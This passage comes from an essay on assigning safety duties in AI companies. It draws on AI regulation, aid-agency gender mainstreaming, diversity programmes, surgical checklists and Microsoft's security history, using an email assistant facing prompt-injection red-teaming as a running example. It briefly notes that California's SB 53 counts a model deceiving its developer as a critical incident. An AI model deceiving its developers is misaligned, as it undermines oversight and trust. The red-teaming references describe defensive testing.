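The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring this kind of detail. Its rules on internal responsibility, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to signatories whose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These companies must define who is responsible for managing the risks at every level of the organisation. The code presumes that a company has done so if it makes four assignments:

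1. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
2. The executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks that their work creates, and assign parts of that responsibility to managers below them.
3. At least one other executive supports and monitors this work, and must not also be responsible for research or product development.
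4. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board, or another independent body, that the arrangements are adequate.

This is close to the three lines of defence, with the people who create the risk responsible for it. An executive in charge of both research and safety, as Mia Glaese became at OpenAI in July 2026, does not seem to fit the third assignment. A company with such an executive could appoint someone else to monitor the risks or try to show that it complies in another way. The code has lighter versions for smaller companies.

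Signatories must also provide suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Their safety frameworks must describe how they allocate responsibility, and they must record key decisions so that they can show them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The code also requires a healthy risk culture but gives only examples of its signs, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on.

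Signing the code is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The chapter also covers models rather than products. A developer assessing its model should consider the software that others may build around it, but the code does not cover most of the duties in Martin's table.

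California's SB 53 is a binding law but gives fewer details about who does what. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but this requirement doesn't specify a post or a budget. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model.

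SB 53 makes the promises in a company's published framework enforceable. Materially false statements about compliance with the framework are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, and California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The state can hold a company to a published statement that its head of safety approves every release, but a statement that "appropriate leaders" review releases promises very little, so a cautious lawyer will presumably prefer it. Petra also can't use SB 53 to decide when to report a leak. The law defines critical incidents by events such as death, injury or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, so stolen mail alone would not normally count.

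The "Govern" part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes documenting roles and lines of communication so that individuals and teams understand them, training staff, and providing resources for an inventory of AI systems. A company could do all this and still assign a duty to a group rather than one person. RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook*, a vendor's guide, describes a committee "with nine names on it" and no accountable person as the most common failure its author sees. That is one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with the volunteer's dilemma.

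ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. Like other ISO management standards, it requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, and the organisation to provide resources and audit itself. NIST compared its framework with the standard's final draft and matched the inventory to ISO guidance on documenting data, tools, computing power and staff. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working management system, but it doesn't establish that Sam's attacks resemble real ones.

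On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is one page long and its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give the reports to an independent board committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

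The companies added dates in December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Of the six details of a duty, these promises include actions and deadlines but no named individual or budget. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, which partly answers who decides after a miss. But the public commitments don't specify what happens if the committee never meets.

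| Rule | Named role | Resources | Proof of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (optional way to comply with a binding law) | Responsibilities at every level; particular posts only as examples | Staff, money, information and computing power | Records of key decisions, for the AI Office on request |
| SB 53 (binding law) | None specified for the framework | None specified for the framework | Published summaries; penalties for false statements and other violations |
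| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, with certification) | Assigned responsibilities; the company chooses the posts | Yes, with documentation | Records and internal audits |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Documented roles; the company chooses the posts | For the inventory of AI systems | Documents, with no required outside check |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no individual | None specified | Outside assessment and reports to the board committee |

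One register of duties can supply much of the evidence for all five. If the email release also included a new model, for example, Martin's written answer to Sam might be one of the key decisions the AI Office could ask to see. The people who do the work should still own the register. If lawyers rewrite its entries for a regulator, Joan and Sam will go back to putting their real doubts in chat messages, which nobody has a duty to answer.

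## What gender, climate and diversity programmes achieved by assigning duties

A register of duties can look complete when managers agree it and be out of use two years later. AI companies haven't been assigning safety duties long enough to show how often that happens. Development agencies (the government departments and international banks that pay for roads, schools and clinics in poorer countries) have been trying to make gender equality part of everyone's job since the 1990s, and their evaluators have repeatedly checked whether it worked.

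### What the agencies set out to do

Agencies had earlier tried separate offices for women, with poor results. *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a synthesis for the African Development Bank, quotes a 1981 account of the women's office at USAID, the American aid agency. The office was supposed to bring women into the agency's projects on a programme budget of a million dollars a year or less. It could urge colleagues to act but had no project money or technical help to offer them, and its data came from overseas missions "for whom paper compliance is a developed art".

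In 1995 the United Nations' Fourth World Conference on Women, held in Beijing, made mainstreaming the main strategy for gender equality, and nearly every agency adopted it. Under the UN's 1997 definition, an agency assesses how any planned action would affect women and men, then takes those effects into account when it designs, carries out, monitors and evaluates the action. For example, before lending money for a rural road, a bank would ask who would use it. If men drive to market and women walk, the road would need a footpath.

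The UN did not mean this to replace specialists. Its principles made the most senior leaders responsible, called for constant monitoring of outcomes and for more staff and money where necessary, and kept both gender units and projects aimed specifically at women. Risby and Todd also quote a recommendation for a central unit to oversee policy, specialists throughout the agency, and rewards for staff who did the work. This mixed arrangement was fairly expensive.

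### How a policy evaporates

*Gender mainstreaming since Beijing* (Moser and Moser, 2005) reviewed the gender policies of international development institutions ten years after the Beijing conference on women. It divided progress into three stages: adopting the terminology, putting a policy in place and implementing it. Most institutions had a policy, but implementation was inconsistent.

People in the field call this loss "policy evaporation". The commitment is strong in headquarters' published policy, weaker in a project's design, weaker again in its budget, and may have disappeared by the time staff carry out the project. It is a gradual form of decoupling. A Council of Europe publication lists the causes that Moser and Moser gave: staff without the necessary skills, hostile organisational cultures, resistance to gender equality itself, and a lack of ownership of the policy.

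Risby and Todd looked for the same pattern across many agencies. They collected about 100 evaluations, then kept 26 that dealt with gender across a whole agency or theme. They left out evaluations of single projects and managers' reviews of their own work. They then coded the 26 for four conditions they thought mainstreaming needed: leadership, enough staff and money, usable procedures, and incentives backed by accountability.

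When a road loan is being designed, somebody should analyse how the road would affect women and men. When evaluators checked the Canadian aid agency's projects, 23% had no such analysis, and another 67% had some that fell short of the agency's own policy. Staff who did the analysis mostly did it to get the project designed and didn't use it afterwards. Dutch aid staff regarded an earlier screening test as "an administrative ritual" that a proposal had to get through.

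Assigned duties also need funding. The European Commission cut its main fund for gender mainstreaming just as its programme of action was due to begin. Many evaluators couldn't work out how much an agency had spent on gender mainstreaming because the agency had no budget line for it.

A duty also needs somebody to insist on it. The UK's aid department made all its staff responsible for gender in principle, and its evaluators concluded that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility". Sweden's aid agency instead named contact people for gender, called focal points, in its embassies. They knew the subject well, but evaluators found in 2002 that their colleagues treated gender as the focal points' job and did nothing themselves. In 2010 evaluators reported that the focal points still had trouble influencing anyone and had too many other duties. At the UN Development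 Programme, focal points were often the most junior staff in the office and had no job description for the role.

In Kenya, trainers reported that courses on gender and similar topics were a "real eye-opener" for some district engineers. But they didn't expect the engineers to champion the issue, because the engineers' performance contracts assessed them on the quality of the roads. If a footpath was left out, an agency might never know. The Asian Development Bank's project reports, for example, had no section for progress on gender, so nobody recorded whether there was any.

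Plans could disappear altogether. Norway's agency followed its 1997 gender strategy with an action plan, but when evaluators looked for the plan some years later, they couldn't find it in the archive. A former adviser told them it had "died a quiet death".

### What the evaluations can and cannot establish

All 26 evaluations stressed leadership to some degree, and 16 cited competing priorities as a problem. Leaders were enthusiastic in the years around the Beijing conference, but by the end of the 1990s they had moved on to poverty targets, corruption and other causes, several with their own mainstreaming programmes and toolkits. In the words of a Swiss evaluation, "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." Some of this inattention reflected hostility to gender equality, but even a manager who cares about all 50 priorities can't attend to them all.

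Evaluations didn't fix the problem either. The World Bank's evaluators found almost the same gaps in incentives and accountability in 1995, 2005 and 2010. The bank's 2001 gender strategy included an elaborate accountability system, but the bank never put it into operation.

Of the 26 evaluations, 20 stressed incentives for people to do the work, but Risby and Todd found that discussion of their effects was "almost entirely hypothetical" because no agency had a coherent system of incentives. Other parts of the synthesis have the same problem. If nearly every agency lacks leadership, money and incentives, evaluators have nothing to compare them with and can't tell which missing condition matters most. Risby and Todd also chose their four conditions before coding the reports, which made it more likely that they would explain the failures in those terms.

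The reviewers had also intended to document results for women, but scaled this back because agencies had recorded so few. The synthesis is therefore strong evidence that agencies didn't do what their policies promised, but much weaker evidence about whether women would have been better off if agencies had kept those promises.

Gender programmes had some successes, mostly in education and health, where staff could easily see how gender related to their work. The European Commission ran a five-day course in Madagascar and followed it up two years later. Trainers had asked what participants needed and adapted the course to local projects. Australia's agency introduced action plans in 2001 but used them unevenly. In 2008 it made monitoring and annual reviews compulsory. Risby and Todd call this a promising practice, though it was too recent for them to say much about results.

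Reviews of climate and development policy found a similar gap. *Mainstreaming climate adaptation* (Runhaar and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on building preparation for floods, heat and other effects of climate change into fields such as water management and town planning. It found that authorities often adopted plans without carrying them out, and that sustained political commitment and cooperation between organisations helped them follow through. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann and colleagues, 2022) found that these UN goals had mainly affected how governments and others talked about development, and had rarely led to changes in laws or budgets.

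Agencies could also change a policy's purpose while carrying it out. The World Bank promoted women's equality as "smart economics", on the grounds that excluding women slows growth. According to Risby and Todd, this was partly a way to appeal to the bank's staff, most of whom were economists. This is a sensible way to win over colleagues, but it makes equality easier to drop where it doesn't increase growth. The Council of Europe publication describes a wider tendency to treat gender equality as a means to other goals, as though it were never good enough as a goal in its own right.

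### Seven diversity programmes in 708 workplaces

Studies of American employers provide more evidence on outcomes, because US law requires larger private employers to report the sex and race of their workforce every year. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined these reports with a survey of when each workplace started and stopped various diversity programmes. The data cover 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years per workplace. The study tested whether the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men rose after an employer adopted a programme.

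The study compared seven programmes, three of which gave somebody responsibility for change. An affirmative action plan is a yearly review of the workforce with written goals, and federal rules for government contractors call for a named person with authority, resources and access to top management. A diversity committee brings together people from different departments to propose remedies and monitor progress. Diversity staff do this work full-time. Two others were meant to reduce managers' bias, one by training them and the other by including diversity in their performance evaluations. The remaining two, networking and mentoring, were meant to give women and minorities the contacts that white men already had.

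The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group, averaged over the years a programme was in place. "No clear change" means the estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
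| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Odds are a group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share, so these figures look larger than the changes people would have noticed at work. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the committee raised white women's share of managers from 23% to about 26%. For black women, the 27% rise in odds meant an increase from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%, or fewer than one additional manager in every 200.

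Still, committees and full-time staff were the only programmes that helped all three groups. By 2002, 19% of the workplaces had a committee and 11% had full-time staff, compared with 39% that had trained their managers. Kalev and colleagues say committees cost little because they need neither extra staff nor expensive consultants.

### How responsibility changed the other programmes

Kalev and colleagues also checked whether training, evaluations, networking and mentoring worked better in workplaces that had a structure responsible for diversity, meaning a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Each worked better for one group. With mentoring, black women's odds rose by about a third in workplaces with such a structure, but there was no clear effect in workplaces without one. Training and evaluations did more for white women where there was a structure. Networking was associated with a fall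 in black men's odds of about 16% without a structure and only about 5% with one.

The researchers tested four programmes on three disadvantaged groups, and four of the 12 combinations showed a statistically clear improvement. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. But the results for individual combinations are less certain than the main results, so it would be unwise to design a programme around any one of them, for instance by offering mentoring only to black women.

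Government contracts similarly changed the effect of training. Among employers without contracts, white women's odds of being in management fell by about 9% after training and black women's by about 11%. Among contractors, white women's odds rose by about 11% and black men's by about 9%. Contractors are subject to federal inspection and typically make somebody responsible for compliance, but the two influences can't be separated in these figures. Signing a contract did not by itself raise the share of women or black managers, but a federal compliance review raised the odds for white women and black men by about 8% each.

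Kalev and colleagues explain the pattern with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that executives who want to achieve a specialised goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. If diversity is everyone's responsibility but no one's main job, managers with production targets will neglect it. A person or committee that reviews the figures every year can ask why a department has promoted no women. Without such a review, a manager may keep promoting the people he knows even after training he fully agreed with.

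This account is plausible, but the study did not observe it. The researchers recorded whether a committee existed but did not measure its budget or what it did at its meetings. The good results for committees also count slightly against the view that every duty needs a single owner. Committees may work because they can get several departments to accept a problem as their own.

### Whether the programmes caused the change

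Employers chose their own programmes, and those that appointed diversity staff may have cared more about diversity in the first place. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as location or a long-standing liberal culture. They also accounted for changes common to all workplaces in a given year.

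This doesn't remove the effect of a change that happens at the same time as the programme. Suppose a new chief executive wants more women in management. She sets up a committee in March and personally promotes three women by December, and the committee gets the credit. Kalev and colleagues tested for such causes by adding markers for two and three years before each programme began. If a lawsuit or a change of leadership had already been raising the numbers, the markers should have shown an effect, but most did not. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme, with similar results. These are good checks, but they could still miss the effect of a chief executive who arrived in the same year as the committee.

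The dates are also a weak point, because the questions went back as far as 1971 and the typical respondent was a personnel manager who had been at the workplace for 11 years. The researchers dropped 102 workplaces whose respondents could not date at least one important programme. The main results still held when they reran the analysis without the years before 1990.

The outcome measure is crude because the federal forms count every job above first-line supervisor as "management". A new assistant manager counts as much as a vice president, so the study can't establish whether the new managers had much power. An employer could also improve its figures by changing job titles, but few workplaces showed the sudden jumps that relabelling would produce, and leaving those workplaces out made no difference to the results.

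The researchers coded each programme as present or absent, so their results average good committees with bad ones. Later research has paid more attention to these differences. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) reviews studies of affirmative action, targeted personnel policies, training and accountability, and examines how particular design features change each practice's effect on hiring and promotion.

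### Why the two records differ

American employers that made somebody responsible for diversity promoted more women and black people, but aid agencies achieved little by appointing gender specialists and focal points over two decades.

Part of the explanation is probably that a company hires a diversity manager to do the job full time, whereas a UN office may give gender work to its most junior person, along with several other duties. Agencies also tended to cut specialist posts once the initial enthusiasm had faded. The Asian Development Bank planned for four gender specialists but had only two from 2005 to 2008, so its staff got much less training than its policy promised. The World Food Programme disbanded its gender unit, which many staff took as a sign that the subject no longer mattered.

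The employers also reported the share of women on a federal form every year, so both a diversity manager and a government inspector could see when it had not changed. Aid agencies rarely had a comparable measure, and staff can meet a demand for words with very little effort. At the World Food Programme, staff scattered standard phrases from the gender policy through their performance reports, which made it impossible to tell what anyone had done.

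Training alone worked poorly both in aid agencies and among employers. This is one of the safer conclusions, because the agencies' evaluators and the researchers who studied employers reached it using quite different methods. The case for full-time responsibility is also fairly strong, because Kalev and colleagues could measure what happened after employers assigned it. The case for budgets and formal authority relies more on failures at aid agencies, where many other things were also missing.

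It is unclear whether incentives help. Evaluators of aid agencies recommended them without having seen them work. In the American study, the closest practice to an incentive was evaluating managers on diversity, which was followed by a small gain for white women and a loss for black men. Appraisals that don't affect pay may be too weak a test, but the result is a reason to try incentives on a small scale first.

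The most encouraging evidence from development work comes from plans for individual projects. An Asian Development Bank report concluded that its project gender action plans produced better results for women and helped projects meet their overall aims. It recommended targets for each part of a project, indicators that someone can monitor, gender specialists on the project team, and committed leadership. This fits the American findings quite well. However, projects with committed leaders might have done better under any plan, and evaluations in Risby and Todd's synthesis found that the same bank struggled to put its plans into practice.

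Agencies have continued to evaluate themselves. In 2011 the African Development Bank, which published Risby and Todd's critique of other agencies, had never commissioned an evaluation of its own gender work. Its *Evaluation Synthesis of Gender Mainstreaming at the AfDB* (2020) covered the 2014–2018 gender strategy and was meant to provide lessons for the new strategy the bank was preparing. It is better to evaluate then than after the next strategy has been agreed, although the World Bank's experience shows that an agency can receive the same findings three times.

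For an AI company, this record supports keeping some people whose main job is safety even after product teams take on safety duties. It doesn't settle whether those people should sit in a central team, because Kalev and colleagues compared workplaces that had a responsibility structure with workplaces that had none. The company will also have no equivalent of the yearly federal count that made diversity managers' results visible. In that respect it is closer to an aid agency, and it should expect safety duties to lapse at much the same points, when managers set next year's budget and when attention moves to the next product after a launch. Two years after the email assistant's release, somebody should check whether Joan's manager still leaves her time for safety work.

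## Building safety checks into daily work

Joan's manager is less likely to give away her safety hours if the email assistant can't launch without the results of her work. Somebody has to remember to look at an entry in a register, but people encounter a check in the release procedure at every release. However, they may learn to get through the check without doing the work it is meant to confirm. Hospitals have unusually good evidence on this because thousands of surgical teams adopted the same safety checklist and hospitals record deaths.

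### A form after the decision, or a gate before it

Suppose Martin, the assistant's product manager, sets a launch for Thursday, and the advertising starts on Monday. On Wednesday Joan reports on a 12-question safety form that some hidden instructions still get through. Somebody files the form, and the assistant launches on Thursday. Her answers couldn't have changed anything, because Martin had already decided to launch.

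A launch gate is a point in development that a product cannot pass until a named person has approved specified evidence. In the email case, the software that sends new versions to customers could block any version the head of safety hasn't approved. Joan might answer the same 12 questions for a gate as for a form, but a bad answer can now stop the launch, provided the head of safety reads it in time to refuse approval.

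The designer of a check has to decide where in the workflow it happens, what evidence it requires, who may waive it and what happens to the waiver afterwards. The answers for the email assistant might look like this.

| Check | Place in the work | Evidence | Who may waive it | What happens to the waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New access | Before anyone builds a feature that can read or do something new | Martin's list of what the feature can reach, with Sam's comments | Head of safety | Ends when testing starts |
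| Old attacks | Overnight, after every change to the code | None of 500 past attacks works | Engineering manager | Ends after a week; if an attack still works, Joan removes the change |
| New attacks | Three weeks before launch | Sam's record of 3,000 attempts, repeated if the model or filter changes | Head of safety | Ends after 30 days; the board sees a list each quarter |
| Switching off | One week before launch | The time Joan took in a drill | Head of safety | Ends after two weeks |

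Early checks are easy to act on, but they can't cover what the team changes later, so the company needs late checks too. Sam's record also has to include which version he attacked, because the team may change the system afterwards.

A sensible company will sometimes need to grant a waiver, which lets a release pass a gate without the required evidence. If customers' mail is leaking, the repair should go out within the hour, without first being tested against 3,000 attacks. If a gate allows no exceptions, people are more likely to evade it, for instance by calling a new product an update. Someone independent of the product should decide whether to grant important waivers, as the Columbia investigators recommended.

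Waivers also need an end date. A company that releases every two weeks and grants one permanent waiver each time will have 52 waivers after two years, and few people will remember the reasons for the early ones. If the head of safety grants the same exception four times in a row, either her pass mark is unrealistic or the company has accepted the risk without saying so. She should find out which, then openly change the mark or stop granting the exception.

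### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud during three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff check the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name, discuss what might go wrong, confirm that the patient has had antibiotics in time, and count the sponges. The surgeon is supposed to wait for the second pause before cutting, which makes it close to a gate.

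In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, four in richer countries and four in poorer ones. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, then recorded outcomes for another 3,955. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

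The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local investigator in charge, the support of its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each investigator where their hospital had been falling short, and visited every site.

The researchers also measured whether staff carried out six of the steps. Before the checklist was introduced, 34.2% of patients received all of the six that applied to them, and afterwards 56.7% did. Even in a well-supported trial, where staff knew that researchers were collecting data, they missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

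The connection between the steps and the results is clear at some hospitals and puzzling at others. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients given antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But one hospital in a richer country was already carrying out all six steps for 94% of its patients. That figure did not change, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, the largest fall among the four hospitals in richer countries.

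Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held briefings, so the briefings may have made the difference there. People may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. The results were much the same whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is some evidence against this, but staff without an observer knew about the study too. The study compared results before and after the change with no control group, so it can't rule out an unrelated improvement, although the researchers kept it under a year to make one less likely.

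### When Ontario made the checklist compulsory

Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist. For *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every hospital when it had adopted the checklist and compared the three months before adoption with the three months after.

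| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Number before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Evidence of use | Staff carried out all six measured steps for 34.2% of patients, then 56.7% | Hospitals' own reports; by 2013 nearly all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% |

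Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues also found no clear benefit among higher-risk patients, such as those having emergency operations.

The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist, objected that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he notes that about a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which almost nobody dies from. He is right that the study could have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the published rates, treating each operation as independent, puts the true change between a slight rise in deaths and a fall of about 18%. But a study of this size would have clearly shown a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

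Critics' favourite explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams weren't really using the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever keeps the record will make sure every box is ticked. In Ontario that person was often a nurse in the operating room, who would have had to report her own surgeon. Gawande adds that the province provided no team training and did not track real use, and that three months was too soon to look for results.

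Observations in British operating theatres give this explanation some support. British hospitals were also required to adopt the checklist, and almost all reported that they had. Gawande writes that teams followed its critical elements in only 9% of observed cases. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* gives a British figure of 55% for checks before surgery. These figures presumably measure different things, but both are far below 100%.

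Gawande also cites better-supported programmes. At 74 American veterans' hospitals that trained their surgical teams, deaths fell 18% relative to other hospitals, and the fall took about three months to begin. An 18% fall is near the edge of the range consistent with the Ontario figures, so the two results may not conflict much. In Scotland, after three flat years, the death rate fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year during a long programme with a local champion in every hospital. Ontario had a single fall of the same size, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but several such falls in a row are more convincing.

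Urbach and colleagues find it telling that few critics considered that the checklist might not work. Their study used the same before-and-after design as the trial those critics admired, with far more patients. They argue that such designs tend to exaggerate benefits. For example, when staff skip the checklist, it is usually for emergency patients, who are more likely to die, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist leaves out many of the deaths. This is a problem for some studies but probably not for Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team finished the list. A better objection to the 2009 result is the size of the reported benefit, since earlier research suggested that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths.

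Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, and many of the checklist's items had been standard practice for years. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, suggests that checklists may not help once complications are rare enough. Complication rates can only be compared loosely, because *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (2014) took them from administrative data, while the eight hospitals had trained people looking for complications. In the four richer hospitals of the earlier trial, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

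Later research hasn't settled the argument. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports mixed results. One of its American studies suggests that weak implementation doesn't explain every poor result. Although the hospital trained, monitored and coached its teams, deaths stayed at about 1%. Infections after bowel surgery did fall, from 24.1% to 11.5%. All 13 studies in a newer review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, used convenience samples.

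Both factors probably contributed. Ontario had less room to improve, and many of its teams probably ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly. Nobody watched the operations, so we can't tell how much each factor mattered. The checklist's supporters have changed what they offer hospitals. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe a twelve-part programme for South Carolina. It is based on the view that surgical teams have to change how they behave and that a checklist alone won't make them. Each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Participation was voluntary, so the hospitals that joined may have been the keenest.

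Whoever was right about Ontario, an AI company should give little weight to a completion rate of 99%, especially when the people reporting it would get into trouble for a lower one. It should check a sample of the underlying work, as Haynes and colleagues did with their six steps, and look at which releases skip the checks. If product teams behave like surgical teams, these will often be rushed releases, where mistakes are more likely.

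### Microsoft's security process, twenty years on

Microsoft's experience with software security covers a much longer period. In January 2002 Bill Gates emailed the whole company that when it had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then built this priority into its development process as the Security Development Lifecycle, which became compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Designers had to work out how someone might attack a product before building it. Programmers used tools that searched their code for known kinds of error, and products had a final security review before release. Many other companies used the lifecycle as a model.

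In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also found that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the attitude in Gates's email.

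The hackers could forge logins because they had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working, and Microsoft was doing this by hand for its consumer accounts. It stopped in 2021 after a large outage of its cloud services. It had not finished building an automatic system for replacing keys, and nothing alerted staff to old ones, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts open the mail of governments and companies.

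Microsoft had in effect granted itself a waiver with no end date when it paused the replacement of keys after an outage. A pause of a week or two may have been reasonable, but this one lasted two years, and apparently nobody had to decide each month whether to continue it. If the engineers had needed a senior executive to renew the waiver, somebody would have had to explain why the automatic system was late.

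The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using an alert its staff had written for a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had given false alarms before, and this one could have been normal activity, but the check worked because the staff investigated anyway.

The Board's findings concern how Microsoft ran its cloud services, managed its keys and told customers about the attack. The Security Development Lifecycle mainly governs how programmers write and release software, so the findings don't quite establish that it decayed. Microsoft's programmers could have followed every step while the people running the login system neglected the keys. In that case, the process had not kept up with the company's move from selling boxed software to running services for more than a billion customers. Gates's email had included "global Web services", so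 the company at least knew that the principle should extend to them.

Some of the problem looks like ordinary decay, with a priority slipping a little each year. The Board describes a series of decisions that put security investment and risk management behind other goals, and it was troubled by another breach, by Russian intelligence, that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. The Board also asked Google, Amazon and Oracle what they did, and found that each protection it recommended was already in use at one or more major providers. This makes it harder for Microsoft to argue that its decisions look bad only in hindsight, as some decisions will in any inquiry that starts from a disaster.

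The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with dates and hold senior people to it, and that the company consider giving security work priority over new features until security improved. Microsoft had announced a security programme in November 2023 and later tied part of its executives' pay to security. The Board's recommendations largely repeated what Gates had asked for 22 years earlier. An AI developer with a respected safety process should therefore review what the process covers whenever the business changes, for example when its engineers begin using models before release.

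### Security champions

Many software companies also appoint security champions, developers who give special attention to security in their own team and pass questions and knowledge between the team and the security specialists. Safety champions would appeal to an AI company because one on the email team would cost less than a full-time specialist and would know the code.

The evidence for security champions is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) bases its recommendation of champions on practitioners' webinars, which can show what people do but not whether it helps. The closest thing to a test is a study in which Weir and colleagues ran security training and workshops with eight development teams over four months. According to *How far are German companies in improving security through static program analysis* (2022), the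 study found the activities helpful even for teams without a security expert. That finding is about workshops, though, and a champion might achieve more or less.

Software developers' complaints suggest that a champion would often lack the support she needs. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts at 12 companies in Germany. The main obstacles were complexity, low awareness of security and unsuitable processes, all made worse by a shortage of skilled people. A champion can raise awareness, but she can't do much about the process unless somebody gives her authority over it, and a company short of skilled people will be tempted to treat her as a substitute for hiring them.

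The aid agencies' gender focal points had a job similar to the safety champion's, and their colleagues left the work to them. To avoid this, the company would need to give the email team's champion paid hours and direct access to the head of safety, and the launch gate should not depend on her. The company could judge whether she helps by comparing how quickly her team repairs known faults before and after her appointment.

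### What privacy officers and engineers each describe

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, draws on interviews with leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and Europe. The most successful officers had access to top management, treated privacy as a matter of customers' trust more than legal compliance, and placed people responsible for it in the business units. Interviews with people in other roles might have produced different findings. The arrangement is close to the mixed one that many experts on responsible AI favour.

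Ari Waldman talked to engineers and others who design products, and reported in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) that the privacy officers' ambitions had made little difference to their work. Engineers tended to think of privacy narrowly, as telling users what data the company collects or encrypting that data, and considered it haphazardly while designing.

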